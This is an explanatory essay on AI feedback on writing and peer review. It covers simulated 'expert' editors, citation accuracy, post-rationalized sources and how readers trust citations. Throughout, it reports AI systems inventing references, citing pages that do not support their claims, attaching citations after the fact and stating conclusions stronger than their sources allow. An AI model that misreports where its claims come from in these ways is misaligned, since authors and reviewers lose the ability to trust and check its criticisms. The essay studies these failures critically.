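Digital twins given hundreds of a person's answers did almost no better than those given only a few demographic facts, and the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. The twins did only modestly better than a model given no information about the person. The paper suggests that they may mostly rely on stereotypes about people of a certain age or background.

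As with essay marks, a model can score well on accuracy by predicting a middling answer for everyone. Correlation is a better measure because it shows whether the twins capture the differences between people. Suppose three editors rate how badly a draft's opening needs rewriting, from 0 to 10, and answer 4, 5 and 6. A model that predicts 5 for each of them is 93% accurate, but its predictions don't show which editor is the strictest. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a large follow-up study of the people in *Twin-2K-500*, in which the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only about 0.20 on new material. Squaring that gives 0.04, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. The twins' answers also drifted toward the average person's.

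*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a digital twin can succeed on one kind of comparison and fail on another. A simulated Angwin might correctly give more weight to evidence than to elegant phrasing, because most investigative journalists do. But it could still miss every way in which Angwin differs from her colleagues, and those differences are the only reason to use her name instead of "an investigative journalist".

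These results don't apply directly to famous writers. For the people in the surveys, the model had only their survey answers to work from, while a model may have been trained on millions of words by and about Stephen King, which should make him easier to imitate. But the twins had an advantage too, because developers built them from survey answers and then asked them to predict more survey answers. A model that imitates an editor usually has to work from books and articles to predict a different kind of writing, comments on drafts.

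### Sounding like someone and judging like them

Writers show their style in everything they publish, but their opinions about other people's drafts are mostly in private emails, marked-up documents and conversations. A model therefore has far more material for learning how Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, talks than for learning how she edits. The comment that Grammarly attributed to her suggested adding a digression and cited her podcast as the inspiration. Newton, who has often had suggestions from the real Swisher, thought the comment was nothing like hers.

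Published work also doesn't show the decisions that produced it. A reader of a newspaper article can't see the openings the writer threw away, or tell which sentences came from someone else at the paper. Mehrotra said of inferring an editing style from published writing, "I just think it's not possible." Bernoff likewise argues in *Grammarly and editorial identity theft* that editing in the style of an individual "isn't a thing".

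Some writers publish their views on editing. Stephen King's *On Writing* is full of advice and includes part of a story with his corrections marked on it. A model could apply that advice to a new draft, and a reader could check its comments against the book. The model would still have to guess how King would weigh one piece of advice against another, or when he would make an exception.

Readers can easily mistake style for judgment because style is the part they can check. Someone who has heard a hundred episodes of Swisher's podcast will notice at once if a comment in her name is too polite, but has probably never seen her edit a column and so can't judge whether the substance is like hers. A dull list of the objections Swisher would raise wouldn't sound like her, but it would simulate her as an editor much better than a comment that only matched her style.

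### A test of judgment

A convincing test would use unpublished drafts, because the model might already have learned what the editor changed from the final version of a published article. The real editor would comment on each draft without seeing any AI feedback, and the model would comment under the editor's name without seeing the editor's comments. Other people would then decide which comments made the same point, using versions of the comments rewritten in one plain style so that they couldn't match them by wording.

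Some overlap would occur even if the simulation were useless. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one human reviewer made about a quarter of the criticisms that another had made of the same paper, without trying to imitate anybody. The test therefore needs comments from the same model with no name and with a different editor's name. It also needs a second set of comments from the real editor, made some weeks later, to show how consistent the editor is. Here are some invented results:

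| Source of the comments | Share of the editor's original comments matched |
|---|---|
| The same editor, some weeks later | 60% |
| Model with the editor's name | 33% |
| Model with another editor's name | 31% |
| Model with no name | 30% |

Compared only with the editor's own consistency, the simulation looks fairly good, since it scores 33 out of a possible 60. But the model matched 30% without any name. The name added 3 points, when a perfect simulation would have added 30:

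(33 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 10%

Most of what looked like imitation was advice the model gives anyway. The sample was only a handful of drafts, so even those 3 points could be due to chance.

The share of matches doesn't show how much of the model's other advice the editor would disown. A simulated Angwin could repeat a third of her comments and still propose the story about Laura. To measure this, the researchers could mix the model's comments with the editor's earlier ones and some from other people, and ask the editor which they would give. The editor shouldn't know where each comment came from, because people who dislike being simulated may reject a comment for coming from a machine.

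Newton came closest to running such a comparison on Expert Review. He had already edited his colleague's column about the protest when he put the first draft through the tool. He had suggested tightening the opening, cutting some background and using the protest to explore the wider backlash against AI. Under Carreyrou's name, the tool had suggested adding chants and chalk dust. Newton also hoped to see its suggestions under his own name, but it never offered him as a reviewer.

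## Tying criticisms to quotations and cited sources

A reader can check a criticism more easily if it comes with the sentence it objects to, or with a source for the rule that the sentence breaks. There is little direct evidence that this kind of grounding makes criticisms more often right. Models that can search the web now mostly cite real pages, but in a large test from May 2026 those pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements that leading models attached to them.

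A quotation shows which words a criticism is about, and an outside source shows where its standard comes from. Some criticisms need only one of these. If a paper gives two different sample sizes, quoting both sentences is enough. A complaint that a sample is too small also needs a source, because the paper doesn't contain a standard for how large the sample should have been.

### One criticism in three forms

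Suppose a student's report contains this paragraph:

Few students replied to the survey, so readers should treat the results cautiously. We could not determine whether the students who didn't reply were less satisfied.

An AI reviewer could object to the wordiness in three ways:

- **In an expert's voice:** "In my thirty years as an editor, I have seen paragraphs like this lose readers. Tighten it."
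- **As a bare assertion:** "This paragraph is wordy."
- **With a quotation and a source:** "You write 'Owing to the fact that few students replied'. William Strunk's *The Elements of Style* (1918), under rule 13, 'Omit needless words', replaces 'owing to the fact that' with 'since' or 'because'."

All three are right about the paragraph, but they give the student very different things to check:

| What the student can check | Expert's voice | Bare assertion | Quotation and source |
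|---|---|---|---|
| Which words are at fault | No | No | Yes, by finding the phrase |
| Where the standard comes from | No | No | Yes, by looking up the rule |
| Whether the suggested fix follows the standard | No fix given | No fix given | Yes, by comparing the two |

The expert's voice adds only a claim to thirty years of experience, which a model doesn't have. The edition of *The Elements of Style* matters because "Omit needless words" is rule 13 in Strunk's original but rule 17 in the fourth edition of the later version by Strunk and E. B. White. A student who looked up rule 13 in that edition would find a rule about paragraphs and might conclude that the model had made up the reference.

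Looking up the source also shows how much of the criticism it supports. Strunk adds that being concise doesn't mean leaving out all detail. The rule therefore supports replacing five words with one, but not deleting the second sentence, which describes a real weakness in the survey. The book is one teacher's advice, so it can't prove that readers would prefer the shorter version.

### From search to citation

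Producing a grounded criticism takes four steps. The system retrieves passages that might be relevant, from the work itself or from the web. The model selects the ones it needs, then writes the criticism with a quotation or citation attached. Finally, a person or program checks the result against the source.

Models often cite documents without opening them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that GPT Luna 5.6 worked almost entirely from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters. It opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. A snippet of that length can contain a rule but often leaves out the exceptions.

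*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that write an answer first and look for sources afterwards. Others read some documents, write the answer, and then run a second search for something to cite. In both cases the citation can't show where the answer came from. A system that adds citations as it writes may do better, but it still might not have used the passages it cites.

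A reader who wants to rely on a citation therefore has four questions to ask:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it say this?
3. Does it apply here?
4. Did it shape the criticism, or did the model add it afterwards?

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that no current benchmark follows the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage in the source, to the source's reliability. Researchers have measured each step separately, on different models and mostly on research reports or factual questions instead of reviews, so multiplying the error rates for each step wouldn't give the share of citations in a review that pass every test.

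### Does the source exist?

Models that work from memory still invent many references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. The five models released in 2026 invented 35.3% of their answers. Across all 26 models, the rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model.

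Opus 4.8 did well partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented. The test may have been harder than ordinary use, since 50 of the passages came from published papers that had cited a nonexistent source at that point, and a suitable real reference may not have been easy to find.

Many references to real papers also had wrong details. Among those with a real title and a working identifier, the year was right 95.8% of the time, but the full author list was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and invented the rest, so someone who checks only the first author and the year would miss most of these mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers about equally often, but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of them and Sonnet in 28.7%.

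Two other tests found similarly wide ranges in the share of references that models invent. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the share ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 across ten models. *GhostCite* (2026) found a range of 14% to 95% across 13 models, and letting the models search online had no consistent effect.

That last result is surprising, because search should help a model find real sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found lower rates in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, which tested web addresses cited by ten older models with search, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not lead to a page and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. A few may have been real pages that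 the archive missed.

This kind of error is easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and had them correct their own answers:

| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected.

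AI reviews seem to contain few fabricated sources. Biswas and colleagues found almost no citation errors in their sample from AAAI-26, and King and Worthington found no fabricated sources in theirs.

### Does it say this?

A working link to a relevant page is much weaker evidence than it appears. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with citations. Software matched each citation to the sentences before it and opened the page. A model judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts. Here are the results for seven of the models:

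| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The pages GPT-5.4 cited failed to support the facts attributed to them about half the time, although a reader who glanced at one would nearly always be satisfied.

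A sentence scored as unsupported isn't necessarily false. The judge counted uncertain cases as failures. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any that contained the model's own reasoning.

Some claims that fail a citation check may still have support in another source. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims in chatbot answers were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the same answer, or by search results that the answer never cited. These claims were nearly as accurate as those with the right citation, while claims that none of the pages supported were less accurate.

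When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations in GPT-5.4's reports that supported the facts they were cited for fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. They suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too much material to combine. AI reviewers may cite more accurately, because a criticism of one paragraph usually needs only a source or two, especially if they look up each standard separately.

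### Does it apply here?

A reviewer can cite a real source accurately and still hold the work to the wrong standard, as in the demand that a CERN paper release its simulation details. The source may also be too recent. In the study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the scientists' comments were about AI reviewers citing evidence that the papers' authors could not have known about because it appeared later. Kim and colleagues' public review service now lets users filter out sources published after a chosen date.

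None of these studies measures how often AI reviewers apply a real standard to the wrong work. The nearest evidence is about a similar mistake that Singha Roy and colleagues call *smoothing*, which is drawing a conclusion stronger or broader than the sources justify. For each conclusion in a report, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for exceptions and contrary results. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5.

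On 65 research questions, a judge gave 27% of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions a score of 3 or more, which Singha Roy and colleagues consider materially misleading. The figure was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, since a person who scored a sample agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

An AI reviewer could cite a good source accurately and still apply it to the wrong kind of study. For example, it might criticize a study based on 12 long interviews for having too few people, citing a statistics guide that recommends at least 100 participants for detecting small differences between two groups. That recommendation doesn't apply, because the interview study isn't meant to measure a difference between groups.

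Singha Roy and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the models the full text of the documents and telling them to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence:

| What the model had | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and the instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and the instructions | 12% | 25% |

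Neither change alone had nearly as much effect. Instructions can't help a model mention an exception it hasn't read, and a model that has read the exception may still leave it out. An author who wants criticism based on a journal's guidelines could therefore supply the full guidelines and ask the model to state when each rule applies.

### Did it shape the criticism?

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the model relied on that document to produce the statement. A model can name the capital of Germany from its training and then cite any document that agrees. They call this *post-rationalization*.

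Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for post-rationalization by planting a few of the model's own words in the wrong passage. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then copied four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

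Qwen2.5-7B switched to the planted passage for 9% to 15% of its statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions trained to search for correct answers did no better overall. Their training rewarded correct answers regardless of what the model cited.

These rates probably understate the problem for such small models. The test catches a model only if its citation moves to the wrong passage, so a model that answers from memory and then picks the right passage would pass. Wallat and colleagues reported unfaithful rates of up to 57% with an earlier version of the test. That version did not check how often the model would have cited the same passage without the planted words, and Khan and Bhuyan show that omitting this check can greatly inflate the rate. Neither study covers today's leading models.

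If a criticism is right and the source supports it, it matters little to the author whether the model found the quotation before or after producing the criticism. The order matters more when the criticism is doubtful. A model that produces the criticism first can then search for a sentence that fits, and it may find one whether or not the flaw is real. The quotation then looks like the reason for the criticism, although the model added it afterwards.

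### Real quotations behind false criticisms

Kim and colleagues told their AI reviewers to write each criticism as a claim followed by evidence. The claim gives the main point and the journal criterion it falls under. The evidence consists of quotations from the paper, its supplementary files, its code or an outside source, each with a comment on why it matters. This separates the quoted text, which a reader can look up, from the reviewer's conclusions.

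The false criticism of the paper on air pollution in China followed this format. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a real sentence, in which the researchers say they based their calculation on "empirical formulas and future pollutant concentration data". That sentence doesn't mention correcting for bias, but the correction appears elsewhere in the paper.

No quotation can prove that something is missing from a paper. A record of the search would be better evidence, for example that the reviewer looked for "bias", "calibration" and "observed" in the main text and the supplementary files. The search could still miss a passage that uses different words, but the author could see at once where the reviewer had not looked.

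The scientists rated the evidence only for criticisms they had already accepted, so their high ratings don't show how convincing the quotations behind false criticisms were.

Requiring every criticism to quote the paper could also lead a model to stop reporting omissions, which have no sentence to quote and which AI reviewers already tend to overlook. Asking for either a quotation or a record of the model's search for the missing material would avoid this.

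### Programs that check criticisms

Simple software can check whether a quotation appears in a draft, but checking whether the criticism follows from the quotation is much harder. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a method that turns each comment in a review into a question, retrieves passages from the paper, drafts a rebuttal and checks whether the passages support the rebuttal. For the air pollution paper, the question would be whether the researchers corrected for the bias, and the method would work only if it retrieved the right lines.

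A reviewer can also criticize a claim that isn't in the paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes CLAIMCHECK, a benchmark that tests whether a criticism is based on the claim it challenges.

*TADDLE* (Duan and Li, May 2026) uses one model to divide a review into statements and pass them to four tools. One tool compares factual claims with the paper under review, and another classifies any errors. A third checks whether each criticism suggests a usable revision, and the last looks for bias and hostility. A smaller model, trained on experts' judgments, then determines whether the review is deficient and in what way.

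Duan and Li tested the system on 90 AI reviews of ten papers, none of which it had seen in training. Experts considered 28 of the reviews deficient. The system's accuracy was 90.0% and its F1 was 0.823, which implies that it found about 21 of the 28 and wrongly flagged about two others. Calling every review acceptable would have been right 69% of the time. The best competing method had an F1 of 0.661, but with so few reviews the difference was not statistically significant.

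The system was much less reliable at identifying what was wrong with a review, with an F1 of 0.483 across the six types of defect. An author needs to know what is wrong with a review more than they need a verdict on the whole review, because a review with one false claim may also contain several good criticisms.

It's also unclear how much the fact-checking contributed. Removing the tool that compares claims with the paper lowered F1 to 0.744, while removing the one that checks for bias and hostility lowered it to 0.681. Duan and Li produced many of the deficient reviews by telling models to behave badly, for example by being dismissive, so tone may be a better sign of a deficient review here than in ordinary AI reviews.

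Turning off searches of outside literature lowered F1 to 0.690. Duan and Li conclude that outside sources provide something the paper can't. But the system searched only 0.04 to 0.05 times per review, or about four times in 90 reviews, and turning search off led to about eight more wrong verdicts. The information from so few searches can't easily explain all the added errors. The experiment also doesn't show whether sources help an author judge a criticism, because it tested only their use by a program checking reviews.

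### Rebind and commissioned commentary

Another way to avoid misattributed advice is to have a person supply the words. Rebind, a reading service that the philosopher John Kaag works on, pays scholars and writers to record original commentary on classic books. Kaag told Asaf that he spent 30 hours recording his thoughts and answers about Thoreau's *Walden*. When a reader discusses a book with the service, it quotes the commentary word for word and names the commentator.

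Rebind (2024) launched with five books, whose guides included Kaag and the novelist John Banville. Kaag's university, UMass Lowell, reports that Margaret Atwood and Doris Kearns Goodwin had also signed up. According to Publishers Weekly, the company was considering licensing existing commentary from publishers.

Grammarly's Expert Review attached real names to generated advice, often with faulty links. With Rebind, by contrast, the source exists and the named person did say the words, if the system works as Kaag describes. The software could still choose an accurate quotation from Kaag that doesn't answer the reader's question. Kaag also has a stake in the product, and his description doesn't measure how often it chooses a relevant remark.

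Rebind's commentators discuss famous books, not customers' drafts. An editor could adapt the idea by recording advice on common faults, such as slow openings or unclear methods, and letting a model quote the relevant part beside a passage. The advice would be the editor's, but the model would still be judging whether the draft has the fault. The service would need to disclose this, or readers would attribute that judgment to the editor too.

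### Feedback with and without evidence

Singha Roy and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to comparing grounded with ungrounded feedback on the same work. They had two models revise their own research reports without any new material, with the full text of the documents they had cited, or with a much shorter set of quotations for and against their conclusions. GPT-5 scored the results against criteria written by experts:

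| Material for the revision | Gain for GPT Luna 5.6 | Gain for Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Full documents | 4.1 points | 9.7 points |
| Selected quotations | 4.4 points | 12.0 points |

The quotations were at least as useful as the full documents, although they contained about a tenth to a fifth as much text. This suggests that a reviewer who finds the right passages can help a writer more than one who only asks for another draft. But the reports revised with quotations were two to three times as long as the originals, while those revised without new material were about one and a half times as long, and model judges tend to rate longer text higher. The writers were also models, which may respond to evidence differently from people.

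None of these experiments isolates the effect of a named, documented source. In the revision experiment, the models that received no quotations also received no criticism, so the gain combines the effect of pointing out a problem with the effect of proving it.

Researchers could directly test whether requiring evidence makes a model's criticisms more accurate by having one model review the same drafts under three sets of instructions: to give its criticisms alone, to quote the passage behind each one, or to quote the passage and cite a source for the standard it applies. Specialists would then rate the criticisms with the quotations and sources removed, so that the evidence couldn't influence their ratings. A fourth version could ask the model to name an authority without quoting or citing anything, to test whether naming one improves the criticisms by itself.

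## Whether readers check, and what checking changes

A quotation or link supporting a criticism doesn't help an author who never looks at it. In experiments and browsing records from 2024 and 2025, people looked at the sources behind about a quarter of AI answers at most, and often far fewer. AI comments can still improve people's judgment, but people tend to accept a verdict that comes with a persuasive explanation, even when it is wrong. Giving reviewers a list of faults can also stop them from looking for others.

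### When a check is worth the time

Suppose an AI reviewer tells a student to redo an analysis with a different statistical test, which would take an hour. The student expects 15% of the reviewer's criticisms to be wrong, roughly the share of GPT-5.2's criticisms that scientists rejected in the study by Kim and colleagues. If a check would reveal 80% of the wrong ones, it saves on average

chance that the criticism is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of acting on it = 0.15 × 0.80 × 60 = 7.2 minutes.

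If the reviewer gave no evidence, the student might need 10 minutes to find the rule in a textbook, which is more than the check saves. With a quotation and a link to the rule, the check might take 2 minutes and be worthwhile. The answer also depends on how much work the criticism demands:

| Time wasted by acting on a wrong criticism | Average saving from a check | Worth 2 minutes? | Worth 10 minutes? |
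|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.6 minutes | No | No |
| 1 hour | 7.2 minutes | Yes | No |
| 5 hours | 36 minutes | Yes | Yes |

This calculation leaves out the risk that a check leads the student to reject a correct criticism. It also assumes that the student knows how often the reviewer is wrong. If a fluent explanation convinces them that only 2% of its criticisms are wrong, a check on the one-hour job seems to save only about one minute on average, so even the 2-minute check seems not worth doing. Evidence can therefore make a check quicker but also make it seem less necessary.

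Jain, Bridgers and colleagues note in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that people who rely too much on AI are often making a rational trade-off of this kind. But a peer reviewer has less reason than the student to check an AI criticism before passing it on, because the submission's authors will lose the hour if it is wrong.

### How often people look at sources

People say they check AI answers fairly often. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025. Of these, 39 said they never verified answers, 14 said always, and the rest said sometimes.

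Browsing records suggest that people rarely check the sources an AI cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. The study counted clicks on only the first three sources, and many searches were probably too trivial to be worth checking.

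The rates are higher when researchers ask people to judge the answers, but still low. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with some chatbots that gave poor references.

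None of these studies covers authors reading criticism of their own work. Authors have more at stake, and 39% of the people surveyed said they double-check when a subject is important. Authors can also recognize a misquotation of their own draft without opening anything. They would probably check quotations more often than these figures suggest, but checking a link to an outside standard takes as much effort as checking any other link.

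### Random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations make people trust an answer. In March 2024, 303 people each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations were given random links taken from answers to other people's questions.

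Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted answers with valid citations most. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Each citation appeared only as a number in brackets unless participants moved the mouse over it to see the web address, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For most answers, they couldn't have known whether the citation was relevant to the question.

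People who looked at a citation trusted the answer less, but this may be because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to look. However, answers with random citations that people had looked at averaged 7.55 for trust, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations, as would be expected if finding an irrelevant link cancels the trust a citation adds. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which can make chance differences look significant.

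*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often chatbots cited sources was a poor guide to their accuracy.

### What people gain by opening a source

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from an AI. The AI was wrong half the time, and the researchers varied whether it gave an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people answered correctly:

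| What the AI gave with its answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But those links led to real and mostly accurate pages, and an author is in a worse position when the page an AI reviewer cites doesn't support its criticism.

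Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When people did open one, they took about a minute longer. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24.2% if they had sources but left them closed. Checking may not explain this difference, because more careful people may have opened more sources. Even after opening one, people still gave the AI's wrong answer 63% of the time.

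People could spot some errors from the answer alone. One wrong answer contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside population figures of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers with contradictions like this 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

### Confidence labels and expert names

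Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people in June 2025. Each person saw one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Some answers were wrong, including advice to water a snake plant every day. The researchers added source icons, confidence labels, a percentage or a sentence about how widely accepted the answer was.

These additions had small effects. People shown a sign of high confidence from the AI rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so a confident label influenced people about as much as a correct answer did. Once the researchers revealed which answers were correct, the type of label no longer affected trust. Readers of AI reviews seldom get such a clear correction.

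One version of the plant answer began by claiming that plant experts agreed on the advice, which is close to an appeal to unnamed experts. The experiment can't isolate the effect of this claim because the researchers combined that version with others that expressed doubt or didn't mention experts. People in the combined group did not rate accuracy significantly higher than people who saw no label.

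Apparently no experiment has compared how people respond to the same AI criticism with and without an expert's name or title attached. Human reviewers who can see who wrote a paper tend to judge work by famous authors as more accurate, so a name like Stephen King's probably affects how writers receive advice.

### AI comments on reviews at ICLR 2025

People may respond differently when the work is their own. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized experiment at ICLR 2025 in which an AI commented on human reviews of papers. The AI prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed out questions the paper already answered, and flagged unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see its comments, and reviewers could ignore them.

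An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system ran five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two drafted comments separately, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth put the rest in a standard format. Four automated tests then checked that the comments were constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than repeat the review and had the right format. If the comments failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it posted nothing.

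The experiment covered 44,831 reviews, and the researchers randomly selected about half for feedback. The AI found nothing to improve in 2,692 of the selected reviews, the tests blocked its comments on another 829, and it posted comments on the remaining 18,946. None of the four tests checked whether the comments were true. To limit mistakes, the researchers told the AI to claim that a reviewer had overlooked something only if it was certain and could quote the passage, so it rarely made such claims.

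Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Their revisions used about 12,200 of the AI's roughly 70,000 suggestions, according to an estimate by Claude. Two of the published examples show different ways of using the feedback:

- A reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 with a particular dataset.
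- Another reviewer had complained that a paper tested only one kind of visual task. The AI offered two sample questions about other tasks, and the reviewer pasted them into the review word for word.

The first reviewer seems to have checked the paper and found a better question. The second may have agreed with the AI's questions or accepted them without checking, and counting accepted suggestions doesn't show which.

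Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. Zou and Thakkar describe this in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* as an improvement in 89% of cases. But the comparison included only reviews by people who had adopted more than 60% of the AI's suggestions, so the result doesn't apply to everyone who received feedback. The revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and readers tend to prefer longer reviews even when the extra words are padding. Nobody measured whether the criticisms became more accurate.

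The feedback had little or no effect on decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about three percentage points in the acceptance rate.

Using AI to write a review may have a different effect from using it to comment on a finished one. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an analysis in which papers that received an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers. For borderline papers, the gap was 4.9 points. Reviewers' AI use was inferred and not randomly assigned, so other differences between the reviewers could explain part of the gap.

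### When raters know that AI may be involved

Livaudais and Iourovitski, in *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, compared human reviews, AI reviews and reviews by people working with an AI. Between July and September 2024, 60 people reviewed papers in physics, mathematics and machine learning, and 73 others rated the reviews from 0 to 5. Human reviews without AI scored 3.3. The other scores were:

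| AI | AI alone | With a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Symby, built for scientific reviews | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Each combination scored higher than either the human or the AI alone. But Livaudais and Iourovitski both work for Symby's maker, and the ratings measure how good a review looked, not whether its criticisms were right. The analysis also did not account for some reviews being of the same paper.

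The researchers told half of the raters that AI might have been involved. These raters gave an average score of 3.0, compared with 3.7 from the others. This 0.7-point gap is larger than the 0.6-point lead that reviews written with GPT-4 had over purely human ones. The informed raters also tried to identify the AI reviews, but were right only 39% of the time, no better than chance. They seem to have become more suspicious of reviews in general.

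Telling reviewers that AI might add to their reviews had the opposite effect. Their work scored 3.6, compared with 3.2 for reviewers who weren't told. Knowing about AI doesn't always make readers harsher, since respondents in the AAAI-26 survey knew which reviews were AI-written and still preferred them on most questions.

### Whether people judge better with AI

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that a person and an AI should do better together than either alone if the assistance is well designed. It also warns that people given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, found evidence for both claims.

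In one study, people and an AI judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of several people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the people could see search results and quotations that the AI had found.

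Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because many of the people who saw the evidence may have done the task before. More practiced raters later reached 90.3% without help under the same arrangement.

The form of help mattered a great deal. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences:

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
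|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

People given the full package did best when the AI was right but worst when it was wrong, so their overall gain was not significant. Quotations alone helped people without misleading them. For an AI review, this suggests reading the quoted passage and forming an opinion before reading the model's argument about it.

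As the raters gained experience, even the quotations stopped helping, and they were less accurate when they saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence than when they worked alone. Experienced authors may therefore benefit less than beginners from an AI reviewer's explanations and be harmed more by trusting them.

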